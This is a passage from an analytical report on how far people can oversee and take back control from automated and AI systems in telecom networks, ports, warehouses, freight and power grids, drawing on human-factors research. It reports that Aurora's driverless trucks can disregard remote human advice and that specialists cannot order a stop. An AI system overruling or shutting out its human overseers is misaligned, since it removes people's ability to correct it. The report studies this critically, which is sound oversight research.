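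These figures are counts of scenarios, and the average operator on the list has only two or three. An operator could have two scenarios at Level 4 and still be at Level 2 overall. The figures are therefore consistent with TM Forum's March 2026 report, which places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In the report's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% of respondents said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

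Other surveys give different results, partly because they ask different questions. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that only 6% of operators reported having a highly autonomous network. In a 2025 survey by Bain & Company, a consultancy that works with TM Forum, 20% of operators said they had reached Level 4 or 5 in selected parts of the network. The consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network. That is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's estimate unless the samples or rating methods differed a great deal.

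Automation also varies widely between kinds of work. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyzes self-assessments from 45 operators. Saving energy was among the most automated jobs, with an average score of 3.9, while fault management averaged 2.7. Change management, which covers alterations to equipment and its configuration, averaged only 1.9. People therefore still do much of the work in which one mistake can disable a large part of a network. Bain attributes the low score mainly to old, complicated software and to data split between departments. As at ERCOT, these are practical obstacles that engineers could remove.

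In *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson, an executive at Blue Planet, told Fierce Network that operators have probably exaggerated their automation in publicly claiming to be between Levels 3 and 4. He said one very large North American carrier had privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argued that automating a single function doesn't qualify as Level 4.

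Blue Planet sells network automation software, so it benefits if operators believe they are behind. Anderson's example is a single unnamed company. But his general point is plausible, since Bain puts most operators at Levels 1 to 2 across all their work, and operators have reasons to look advanced. Di Piazza's complaint is largely about the definition. TM Forum awards Level 4 for a single scenario, and an operator that announces such an award isn't lying unless it implies the whole network qualifies.

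### What a validation certifies

To obtain a validation, an operator first rates itself. An evaluator who has completed TM Forum's training then submits the rating for TM Forum to audit, according to its *DTW Ignite* (2025). After auditing Globe's self-rating of 3.41 for radio fault management, TM Forum lowered it to 3.23, partly because it found no clear evidence that business goals were driving the system.

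The audit depends on the evidence the operator chooses to provide. For security faults, Globe submitted evidence about expired security keys, although it had recorded none in ten months. It did not submit evidence about the 994 attempts at unauthorized access. Its system only notified staff that a key was about to expire, but TM Forum gave this the top grade for generating a solution. The grade made little difference to the total score because security faults counted for only 2% of it.

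Tests on working networks could provide stronger evidence. TM Forum (2026) announced in March that a Chinese government think tank, CAICT, would run such tests in China. China Unicom completed the first one for a core network, the central part that routes calls and data, and scored 3.8 for fault management. Over a month, 98.3% of its software's diagnoses succeeded, according to PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026). That announcement mentions no test of whether engineers could do the work without the software.

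Globe's assessment also doesn't test whether people could stop the system in time or run the network without it. Its eight questions, each with up to four graded answers, are about what the software can do. Even in the top answer to the question on intent, people still have to confirm the targets and policies that the system generates.

The score isn't a reliable guide to how often people approve actions. Identifying and locating faults makes up 40% of it, while deciding on a fix counts for 10% and carrying it out for 5%. Globe's figures fit a weighted average in which the top answer is worth 4 points and the next about 2.5. Suppose one operator gives the top answer for everything except that a person must confirm each decision and then use the system to carry it out. It loses 0.15 × 1.5 points and scores about 3.8. A second operator lets its software act without approval and gives the top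 answer for everything except identifying faults, which the software does by rules that engineers wrote. It loses 0.2 × 1.5 points and scores 3.7, less than the operator whose staff approve every fix.

A Level 4 validation is good evidence that software does most of a particular job. How easily people could take the job back depends on how many of them still know how to do it. Operators want autonomy partly so that they can employ fewer people. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its operations centers reduced the staff needed for back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30%, according to Fierce Network. Some of those people may have moved to other jobs in the company, where they could still help in an emergency. Keeping them all on standby would not raise an operator's score.

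The reductions could go much further. Cathal Kennedy, the acting technology chief of the Norwegian operator Telenor, described his ideal as a network that runs like an automated car factory with only 20 employees. Roy Chua, an industry analyst, told Fierce Network that within about three years, 20 engineers could run a nationwide network. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so four of the 20 would be on duty at any time. If the software failed on a network as busy as Indosat's, those four would face about 175 anomalies an hour and could deal with 24 of them if each took ten minutes.

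## Ports, warehouses and freight under AI control

Port operators divide work between software and people by type of machine. At the most automated container terminals, software drives the vehicles and stacks the containers, while people still control part of each lift on or off the ship.

The largest of these terminals is Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai. One control system there directs 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency*. In 2025 the terminal handled more than 8 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, so a 40-foot container counts as two).

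### From ship to stack at Yangshan

A ship's agent notifies the port 24 hours before the ship arrives. The terminal then plans where the ship will berth, which cranes will unload it and where its containers will go, according to *Construction Guideline of Automated Container Terminal* (2021), a draft from China's transport ministry. Shanghai's Yangshan terminal makes these plans with an operating system that has more than 5,800 algorithm modules (Luo, *Fully automatic container terminals of Shanghai Yangshan Port phase IV*, 2019). Luo doesn't mention whether a human planner approves each plan, but a planner would have hours to change one.

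People are most involved in the next step, lifting containers off the ship, because the ship moves with the water and wind. Each quay crane has two trolleys. A remote operator uses the main one to grip a container and raise it to a safe height, and software then moves it to a platform on the crane. The second trolley, which has no operator, carries the container from the platform to a vehicle. The shipping line Hapag-Lloyd (2019) reported that about 16 crane operators worked in the terminal's control tower, each with two joysticks and six large screens. A few dockworkers under the cranes checked the twistlocks that fasten containers to one another.

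Software chooses the vehicle and its route, and nobody approves the trips. The vehicle finds its position from more than 60,000 transponders in the ground and avoids obstacles by itself. Luo lists real-time monitoring and remote control among the system's functions, so staff can presumably stop a vehicle, but Luo doesn't describe how.

In the yard, two cranes share each block and stack containers up to six high. According to the draft guideline, remote staff only monitor safety and handle abnormal situations, so they are on the loop. Luo describes closer supervision at the landward end, where the cranes load trucks that come from outside the port and an operator can intervene during the lift.

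Much of this software may not be AI in the sense that matters for control. Luo mentions AI alongside evolutionary algorithms and simulation, but doesn't identify any decision made by a learned model. Engineers can write rules for routing vehicles and preventing collisions, and researchers are still working on learned alternatives. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals* applies reinforcement learning to the problem and describes terminal traffic as limited by congestion and poor coordination. Yangshan has a high unreviewed action share, but the share controlled by AI could therefore be much lower.

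### Qingdao's berth-planning agent

An AI agent now plans berths at Qingdao, a large port in Shandong province. Planners there used to combine 132 variables by hand and revise the berth plan several times a day, because a change to one ship could disrupt the whole schedule. The agent, which went into operation in November 2025, produces a plan within seconds and sends instructions directly to port equipment, according to *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. The article's example is a ship carrying iron ore, so the article is weak evidence about how the port plans for container ships.

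A Qingdao port official puts the agent's "berthing accuracy" at around 80% without defining the term. If it means that planners accept about 80% of the agent's plans and change the rest, the port has published something close to an override rate, which operators rarely do. But it could also mean that about 80% of ships berth when and where the agent predicted, which would not be evidence of human involvement.

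Somebody can usually correct a bad berth plan before it does much harm. The AI agent that makes the plan still has some economic discretion, because the plan determines which ships wait, and waiting costs their owners money.

### Remote control that looks like autonomy

Press reports often blur the difference between automated cranes and remotely operated ones. *Qingdao Port Almost Runs Itself* (Sun and Song, 2025) opens with a man using a joystick to unload iron ore from hundreds of meters away, who says one operator can now control two gantry cranes. Software must be handling part of the work, since nobody can continuously steer two cranes at once, but a person is still operating them remotely.

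An article on the Fujian Provincial Government's website describes a terminal in Xiamen that works "without a single frontline worker in sight", but also quotes the operator who controls the cranes with a joystick from a nearby building. *Tianjin container terminal embraces AI, green tech* (Yan, 2026) reports "fully automated and unmanned" loading but doesn't mention whether remote operators remain.

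Specialists define "fully automated" differently. *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023) applies the term to any terminal with unmanned vehicles and yard cranes, regardless of who controls the quay cranes. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that no fully automated container terminal existed, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Yangshan would meet the first definition but not a stricter one, because workers there operate some equipment by joystick.

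The remaining manual step may soon require less human work. In May 2026, ABB, which makes crane control systems, introduced a product that uses AI to pick up and set down containers over the ship. Operators would supervise several quay cranes instead of controlling one, according to MarineLink's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026). Their role would change from direct control to being on the loop, though they could keep the same screens and chairs.

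### What independent studies have found

Most public information about these Chinese terminals comes from port companies, local governments and state media, and their figures don't always agree. Shanghai's government says Yangshan's control system makes the terminal about 30% more efficient than traditional operations. Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Deep-Water Port boosts efficiency with remote operations* puts the terminal's productivity at 213% of a conventional terminal's. The two figures may measure different things, but neither source explains its method.

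Independent studies are less favorable to automation. The International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found no clear evidence that automation was more productive, safer or cheaper. Knatz and colleagues write that terminals generally don't publish productivity figures. One manager said anonymously that remotely operated quay cranes took 20% to 30% longer per cycle than cranes with a driver on board.

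GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found too little research and data on the effects of port automation to draw broad conclusions. Its report *Port Infrastructure* (2024) therefore relies on interviews with 34 interested parties, including ports, companies and unions. A few said that rain or fog can obscure a remotely operated crane's cameras when a driver in the cab could still see, and that automated equipment needs human help with anything unexpected.

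These studies predate the newest software, and Yangshan may well outperform the terminals they cover, but they are good evidence that automated terminals have needed people to handle exceptions. GAO also found a terminal operator that had taken control back after a pilot of remotely run yard cranes. The cranes worked more slowly and the crane operators disliked the arrangement, so the company returned to conventional equipment. Because this was only a pilot, it presumably still had the crews and machines it needed to switch back.

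### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon has more than a million robots at over 300 sites. Many of them carry shelves to workers who would otherwise walk the aisles. A set of AI models called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' traffic, and Amazon says the system has cut their travel time by 10% (Infobae, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*, 2026).

If Amazon turned DeepFleet off and went back to its earlier routing software, trips would take roughly 11% longer, which would be expensive across a million robots but wouldn't stop deliveries. Losing all the routing software would be far worse. Workers could probably fetch some goods on foot, but many of the robots operate in restricted areas that Amazon did not design for people.

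Newer robots make more decisions themselves. In June 2026 Amazon showed a version of its Proteus robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and works out its own priorities, route and timing, according to *Amazon Aktie*, a German article for investors. If an employee told it to clear a loading area, the robot rather than the employee would decide what to move first.

Amazon also had about 1.58 million employees at the end of 2025, but their presence doesn't mean that they control the robots. A worker who has to keep up with a machine is in a poor position to supervise it, and Brad Greenwood, a business professor who studies Amazon's warehouses, warns that robots can "dictate the pace of work". IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* reports that he and two colleagues found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, but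 77% more less-severe injuries, partly because people worked faster. Some of their data came from 2016 to 2019, before DeepFleet.

### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks are much rarer. Aurora, an American company, had 30 self-driving trucks in early 2026, and 10 of them ran without a driver, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. Many of its trucks still carried a human observer because the manufacturers required one. Aurora had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles since April 2025 and expected to have over 200 trucks by the end of 2026.

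Aurora's remote staff have less control than crane operators at Yangshan. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) wrote that a truck requests help when it meets a situation such as an unusual road closure. A specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania then offers information or advice, which the truck follows only if it determines it can do so safely. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the letter describes no way for them to order a truck to stop.

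Aurora's software can overrule the person, which reverses the usual arrangement. Aurora doesn't allow remote control, partly because an intruder could misuse it. At a port with remote cranes, operators can take over a lift, but someone who broke into the network might be able to as well.

Aurora's approach also depends on the truck recognizing bad advice. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. His office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Waymo's cars carry passengers and use different software, so the incident is a reason to test Aurora's claim but not evidence that it is false.

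### Machines per supervisor

Companies publish few measures of human attention, but one is the number of machines each person supervises. ABB says that one operator can supervise around 25 automated yard cranes, because the job is mostly handling exceptions. Quay cranes usually have one operator each, because much of the work over the ship is still manual. Qingdao has one operator for every two ore cranes.

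Yangshan doesn't appear to publish a ratio of machines to people, but ABB's figures allow a rough estimate. If every crane were working, 29 people would control the quay cranes and about five would supervise the yard cranes. Including the vehicles, there would be 305 machines for 34 people, an average of about nine each. That average wouldn't describe anyone's job at the terminal, so a ratio is useful only for one kind of machine at a time.

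The ratio of cranes to human supervisors limits how much attention each crane can get. Someone supervising 25 cranes can give each an average of at most 2.4 minutes an hour. The ratio is also easy to check against a staff roster, and a sudden increase would be a reason to ask what had changed.

It is a weak measure because it leaves out how often the machines need help. Suppose each of the 25 cranes asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes. The operator is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random, a standard approximation for the average wait is

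wait = time per request × b / (1 − b)

where b is the fraction of time the operator is busy. Here b is 0.83, and a crane waits about ten minutes. If each crane needs help only once every five hours, b is 0.17 and the wait is 24 seconds. The ratio is 25 to 1 in both cases. Fog could turn the second situation into the first within minutes by obscuring many cameras at once.

The formula also covers only the problems that a machine reports. If a crane puts a container in the wrong place without raising an alarm, an operator watching 25 cranes is unlikely to notice. A company could plant errors to test whether operators catch them, as CAISO could with its outage assistant.

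Markey asked Aurora for a ratio and the frequency of requests, but the company provided neither. It did disclose that its specialists work 12-hour shifts, so the same ratio might mean less attention at the end of a shift than at the start. Amazon's totals don't show how many employees supervise robots, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio for warehouses either.

### Rerouting the traffic

World trade doesn't yet depend on automated terminals. Knatz and colleagues counted 63 at the end of 2021, compared with about 1,300 container terminals worldwide. *Collaborative scheduling of dual-trolley quay cranes and AGVs via speed-control strategy* puts China's 2023 container total at 310 million TEU, so even Yangshan Phase IV handles less than 3% of the country's containers.

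The terminal matters much more to Shanghai. It handles about 24,000 TEU a day, or about 15% of the 163,000 a day that the whole port averaged in January 2026 (5.06 million for the month). If it stopped, the city's other terminals would have to handle 17% more to make up for it, and they may not have the room. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port expands crane fleet to ease throughput strain* (2025) described operators at Yangshan as working at or beyond full capacity. If the other terminals could handle only 5% more, about 17,000 TEU a day would have to wait or go to another port, which would add up to nearly 120,000 after a week.

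Ships can divert to other ports, so a port is easier to replace than a power grid's dispatch system. Up to half of Yangshan's containers are there only to transfer between ships, and many of these could presumably transfer elsewhere. Containers already in the yard, however, can't leave until the cranes work again. A shutdown at Yangshan Phase IV would therefore cause serious local disruption for days or weeks, but probably not lasting national disruption.

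Driverless trucks are further from being a chokepoint. A trucking company plans to use Aurora's driverless trucks between Dallas and Laredo, Texas, a chokepoint that handles about 40% of freight between the United States and Mexico, according to Aurora. If all those trucks stopped, human drivers would still carry nearly everything. The trucking company says it will move its own drivers to local work, so it would still employ people who could take over the route.

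### Whether a terminal can work by hand

At Yangshan, manual operation mostly means remote control. Luo writes that the cranes and vehicles have no driver's cabs, so nobody can climb up and take over if the network fails. Some operators now sit in a center on the mainland, more than 40 km away. The on-site control room is still in use, but operators who no longer commute to the island might be slow to reach it in an emergency.

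The terminal has backups for individual failures. A standby copy of the software can take over if the first one crashes, although both would presumably share any design error. The draft guideline also calls for yard blocks laid out so that either crane can cover for the other.

If only the vehicle software failed, Yangshan might still be able to move containers slowly using trucks with human drivers. Its quay cranes stand over three lanes for these trucks. Remote operators could perhaps lower containers onto the trucks, and the drivers could take them around to the landward end of the yard. This would need many trucks and much improvisation, and the port doesn't appear to have published a drill for it.

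American ports have kept more of their ability to operate manually, partly because dockworkers insisted on it. After a three-day strike in October 2024, workers on the East and Gulf Coasts won a 62% raise over six years. Their contract reportedly allows some automated equipment only if it comes with paid jobs (Congressional Research Service, *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*, 2025). The workers wanted this rule to protect their income, but it also keeps people at the port who might be able to run it manually. How much this helps depends on whether they still practice operating cranes.

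Automation weakens strikers' leverage, and Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that it eliminated labor disruptions more effectively than managers had expected. Some of that leverage may pass to software suppliers. According to PortNews' *Kalmar and APM Terminals join forces on next-generation terminal automation*, APM Terminals agreed in July 2026 to develop and deploy automation software with the equipment maker Kalmar. APM Terminals has more than 60 locations in 35 countries, and Kalmar also offers such software by subscription. If many terminals ran the same software, one faulty update could stop several at once, and ships would have fewer terminals to divert to.

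PortNews' *HHLA launches remote-controlled rail cranes at Hamburg terminal* reports that the port company HHLA has modified an existing rail crane at Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal so that a person can run it either remotely or from its cab. If the remote link failed, a trained operator could climb up and keep loading trains.

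## Experiments on whether people can take back control

People can override an automated system in time only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

Detection lasts from the start of a fault until somebody notices it, diagnosis until that person knows what to do, and action until the correction takes effect. *SoK*, the review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, includes a similar measure among its five criteria for deployment, but that measure covers only the delay between detecting a problem and containing it, so it leaves out the time before detection, which is sometimes the longest part.

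Suppose a town's water tank contains 2,000 cubic meters, customers use 500 an hour, and a learned controller mistakenly limits the pumps to supplying 300. The tank will be empty in 10 hours. If an alarm sounds at 1,500 cubic meters, the operator learns of the problem after 2.5 hours. She might take an hour to find the cause, and a technician another 1.5 hours to drive to the pumps and start them by hand. That makes five hours, which leaves five to spare. But if the alarm sounds only at 300 cubic meters, the operator learns of the problem after 8.5 hours, and the same work would finish an hour after the tank runs dry.

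People have no such opportunity with a steam turbine. If a breaker disconnects it from the grid at full output, the steam keeps driving it with no load to absorb the power. A turbine with an inertia constant of 4 seconds then gains about 12.5% of its normal speed every second and is 10% too fast after 0.8 seconds. Only an automatic trip can close the steam valves in time. As with a protective relay, people control the trip by choosing and testing its limit beforehand.

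In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar distinction based on how much time operators have. She argued that they can shut down a process by hand if shutdown can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that takes a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For failures between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practiced often on a realistic simulator.

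### Bainbridge's hypothesis

Bainbridge argued that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means taking over after something has gone wrong. Her paper is mainly an argument, but it makes several testable predictions.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner. The expert may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

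Taking back control also depends on knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation or use some of the time left before harm occurs to catch up.

She also doubted that people could watch for rare faults at all. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If the water tank leaked, a controller might speed up the pumps to hold the level, and the operator would see a normal reading until the pumps reached their maximum.

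Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to workers. Running the process manually presumably also kept them in practice.

### People who fall out of the loop

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this hypothesis in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions, and then made the system fail. Participants with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions by themselves. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought they lost awareness probably because they had shifted from working out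 answers to passively receiving them.

This affects diagnosis more than detection. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had studied detection two years earlier, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Over four 30-minute sessions in a simulated cockpit, participants did two tasks by hand while software monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the software's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures efficiently in both conditions.

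Competing demands were therefore part of the problem. A person who supervises 25 yard cranes and spends most of each hour responding when they need help is in the harder situation, even if she would do well in a test of attention alone.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguished complacency, which is checking the automation too little, from automation bias, which is giving its advice too much weight. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A dispatcher might miss an overloaded line because the software did not flag it, or might open a line because the software recommended it, even though another display shows that doing so is dangerous.

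Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias occur among experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias can affect teams and is not prevented by training or instructions. If they are right, telling operators to stay alert or adding a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation protects a company less than it might expect.

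### Licensed crews and rail signallers

More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes the results worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence comes largely from simple tasks, and experiments with professionals have been less clear.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full power station simulator. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the researchers did not observe the expected loss of performance on failure tasks.

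Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment did not test the effect properly. Licensed crews are scarce, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real loss. The rise in awareness is harder to dismiss, because a small sample alone would not explain a result in the opposite direction.

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues) compared levels of automation in rail signalling. Participants reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruption, and their performance varied least at the highest level. This is good evidence that automation can help when trains run late, but weaker evidence about whether people can take back control, because a disrupted timetable is a different problem from a failure of the automation.

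These results suggest that professionals can work with automation and still follow what is happening. But nuclear operators also have written procedures, colleagues in the room and regular simulator training. If those explain the result, it might not hold at a utility that adopted automation to save money on them.

### Drivers with seconds to respond

Researchers have far more data on takeovers from partly automated cars than from control rooms. In a typical experiment, a person in a driving simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. An alert then signals the person to take over, perhaps because of an obstacle ahead, and the researchers time the response.

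*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 82 meters. They responded faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. They were slower if they held a phone or other device. Age had no consistent effect.

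The same team found that take-over times varied more between people when the average was longer. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. If take-over times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the average would be 2.8 seconds, but one driver in 25 would need more than 6. Allowing 5 seconds, almost twice the average, would leave about 8% of drivers without enough time.

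The meta-analysis also measured how fast people took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that people who have more time generally take over more slowly but perform better. An operator who regains control quickly may therefore have skipped part of the diagnosis, so takeover time alone may overstate her performance.

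The 2.7-second figure would be a poor estimate for a grid or water company, because a dispatcher has to reconstruct the state of a network from displays, while a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen. The pattern, including the benefit of extra time, seems more likely to apply.

### Working operators with AI assistants

The EU-funded project AI4REALNET studies AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, and runs until March 2027. Unusually, one of its studies included every user of an AI tool in a working control room.

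GridOptions is a tool for senior operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It forecasts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for relieving them, with evidence for and against each. The operator chooses a plan and gives the switching orders by telephone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the use of such tools in grid control rooms as still at an early stage.

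In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) asked all eight senior operators to complete 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69. Three operators rated the tool's workload, and all gave it the lowest possible score. The researchers had picked two of those three because they did best in the first round, so their ratings probably understate the workload.

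The study shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they can catch its mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they included no case in which the advice was less than ideal. Operators also sometimes skipped the last step, which was to check the exact switching actions in the substation, because they already knew them. Skipping this step is sensible for an expert in a hurry, but it removes a chance to spot an error in the plan.

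By September 2025 AI4REALNET had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios and had built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, according to AI4REALNET's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The report gives no results from operators who had to take over from AI. Other recent studies with professionals, or intended for them, also leave that question open:

| Study | Participants | What it tested |
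|---|---|---|
| TenneT | 8 senior grid operators | Use of a tool that gave sound advice |
| Linköping University | 34 air traffic controllers | Response to advice adapted to each person |
| ENAC | 17 air traffic controllers | Trust in AI at a remote control tower |
| PNNL | 1 pilot participant | A method for testing grid operators with AI advice |
| Railway dispatching | None | AI negotiation in a simulator |

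In a study by Linköping University (2023), 34 controllers each completed 18 simulated runs. They responded better to advice that matched their own preferred distance between aircraft. But a controller who accepts advice because it resembles her own habits may not be checking whether it is right in this case.

According to ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project*, the experiment aimed to understand how people and AI interact and did not measure controllers' performance. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) states that its evidence comes from a simulator and includes no user studies.

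The PNNL study is useful mainly for its method. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) timed how long participants took to put a plan in place to fix a grid problem after it appeared. They also scored how much equipment each participant changed and how far the grid remained outside its limits. A laboratory could use the same measures to test whether people meet the time condition when the advice is wrong.

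*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a way to introduce errors into an AI adviser's recommendations. In one phase the adviser is always right, and in the other it is right 60% of the time and fails under a condition that participants don't know about. In the second phase, someone who accepts all the advice scores 60%, while someone who catches half the errors and rejects no good advice scores 80%.

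This design becomes impractical as AI improves. If an adviser is right 99% of the time, a person who accepts all its advice also scores 99%, and 1,000 cases contain only about ten errors. Researchers can add errors, but then they are testing people with a worse adviser than the one those people will use.

### RAND's simulated grid

People may also struggle with AI that somebody else runs. In a popular article about its research, RAND describes simulations in which a power grid's performance began to slip as more operators adopted AI. According to the article, operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the others' unexpected moves, but the working paper behind it gives a different explanation.

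Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modeled two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much demand to serve. Each earns a payoff from its own business, minus a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. At every step the model picks one operator at random to revise its decision, unless a network fault has disconnected it. The chance that the operator chooses a particular action is proportional to

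exp(T × u)

where u is the action's payoff and T determines how strongly the operator favors good actions. The best action is the most likely, but bad ones remain possible.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI adopters of each type. With one adopter of each type, total welfare rose slowly towards the best level. With a few more (the paper is inconsistent about whether it was three or six of each type), welfare reached that level faster and mostly stayed there. With larger numbers, a growing share of the simulations fell to a much worse level.

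On the model's welfare scale, the best runs ended close to zero and the bad ones at around −4.5 million. When the team restricted every operator to small moves, welfare settled at about −970,000, which was stable but well below the best runs. The model therefore gives some support to letting a few operators make large moves while most remain cautious.

The slip happened because AI adopters occasionally made bad moves, which could be very large given the full range of actions available to them. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could easily correct. These operators acted as a buffer, which shrank as more of them adopted AI. The model does not represent human understanding, so a loss of understanding cannot explain the slip.

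A disastrous move becomes more likely as more operators adopt AI. Suppose 30 operators take turns, and each AI adopter makes a disastrous move on average once in every 1,000 of its turns. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such move is about 18% with six adopters and about 55% with 24. With 24 adopters, fewer cautious operators also remain to absorb the damage.

Tapia and colleagues also tried AI that made decisions more often, lost its connection less often, or chose the best action more reliably, but none of these changes caused the slip. They also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Their copy of that model, in which all operators had the full range of actions and none had AI, slipped in much the same way. The danger in the model therefore comes from large moves that nobody can correct in time, whether or not AI makes them.

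The model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it can't predict a blackout. It does support limits on how far an AI system can move a setting in one step.

### Competence without override

Several recent experiments test whether AI can do an operator's work. Argonne National Laboratory in the US built GridMind, a set of agents that answer engineers' questions about a power grid. A language model interprets each question and plans the steps, and conventional software does the calculations. The paper, *GridMind*, describes the system as a co-pilot that doesn't replace operators.

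In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested the system with six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. All six always found the cheapest way to run a standard test grid with 118 connection points. They then asked the models which five lines would cause the most trouble if they failed. Five models named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named one different line and reported 165%.

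The test had no reference answer, so an operator who wanted to check the models' results would have needed to run the calculation herself. If 165% was correct, the five models that agreed had all missed the worst case, and an operator who took their agreement as proof would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In a sample session on the same grid, the software reported a valid solution in which power stations produced 374 MW less than customers used, which is impossible on a real grid in steady operation. The agent pointed out the mismatch and suggested what to check, but the suggestion is useful only to someone who knows how to follow it up.

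*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of competence. Expert instructors judge AI agents on the simulator curriculum that Britain uses to train and test its controllers. This is much closer to the real job than most academic benchmarks.

The language models in the GridMind tests are over a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But no operators took part, and controllers may still find it hard to take over from an agent that can pass their exam. Better performance could even make takeover harder. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because it gives people the least practice.

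### Designs that improved takeover

Alerts are the simplest improvement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that an alert shortens take-over time by about 65% and a head-up display by about 15%. Control rooms already have alarms, often too many, so the benefit there depends on whether an alarm helps the operator find the cause of the problem.

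Practice also helps. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the same experiment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or on a simulator if that was impractical. She did not test this, and the driving results cover only practice within a single experiment.

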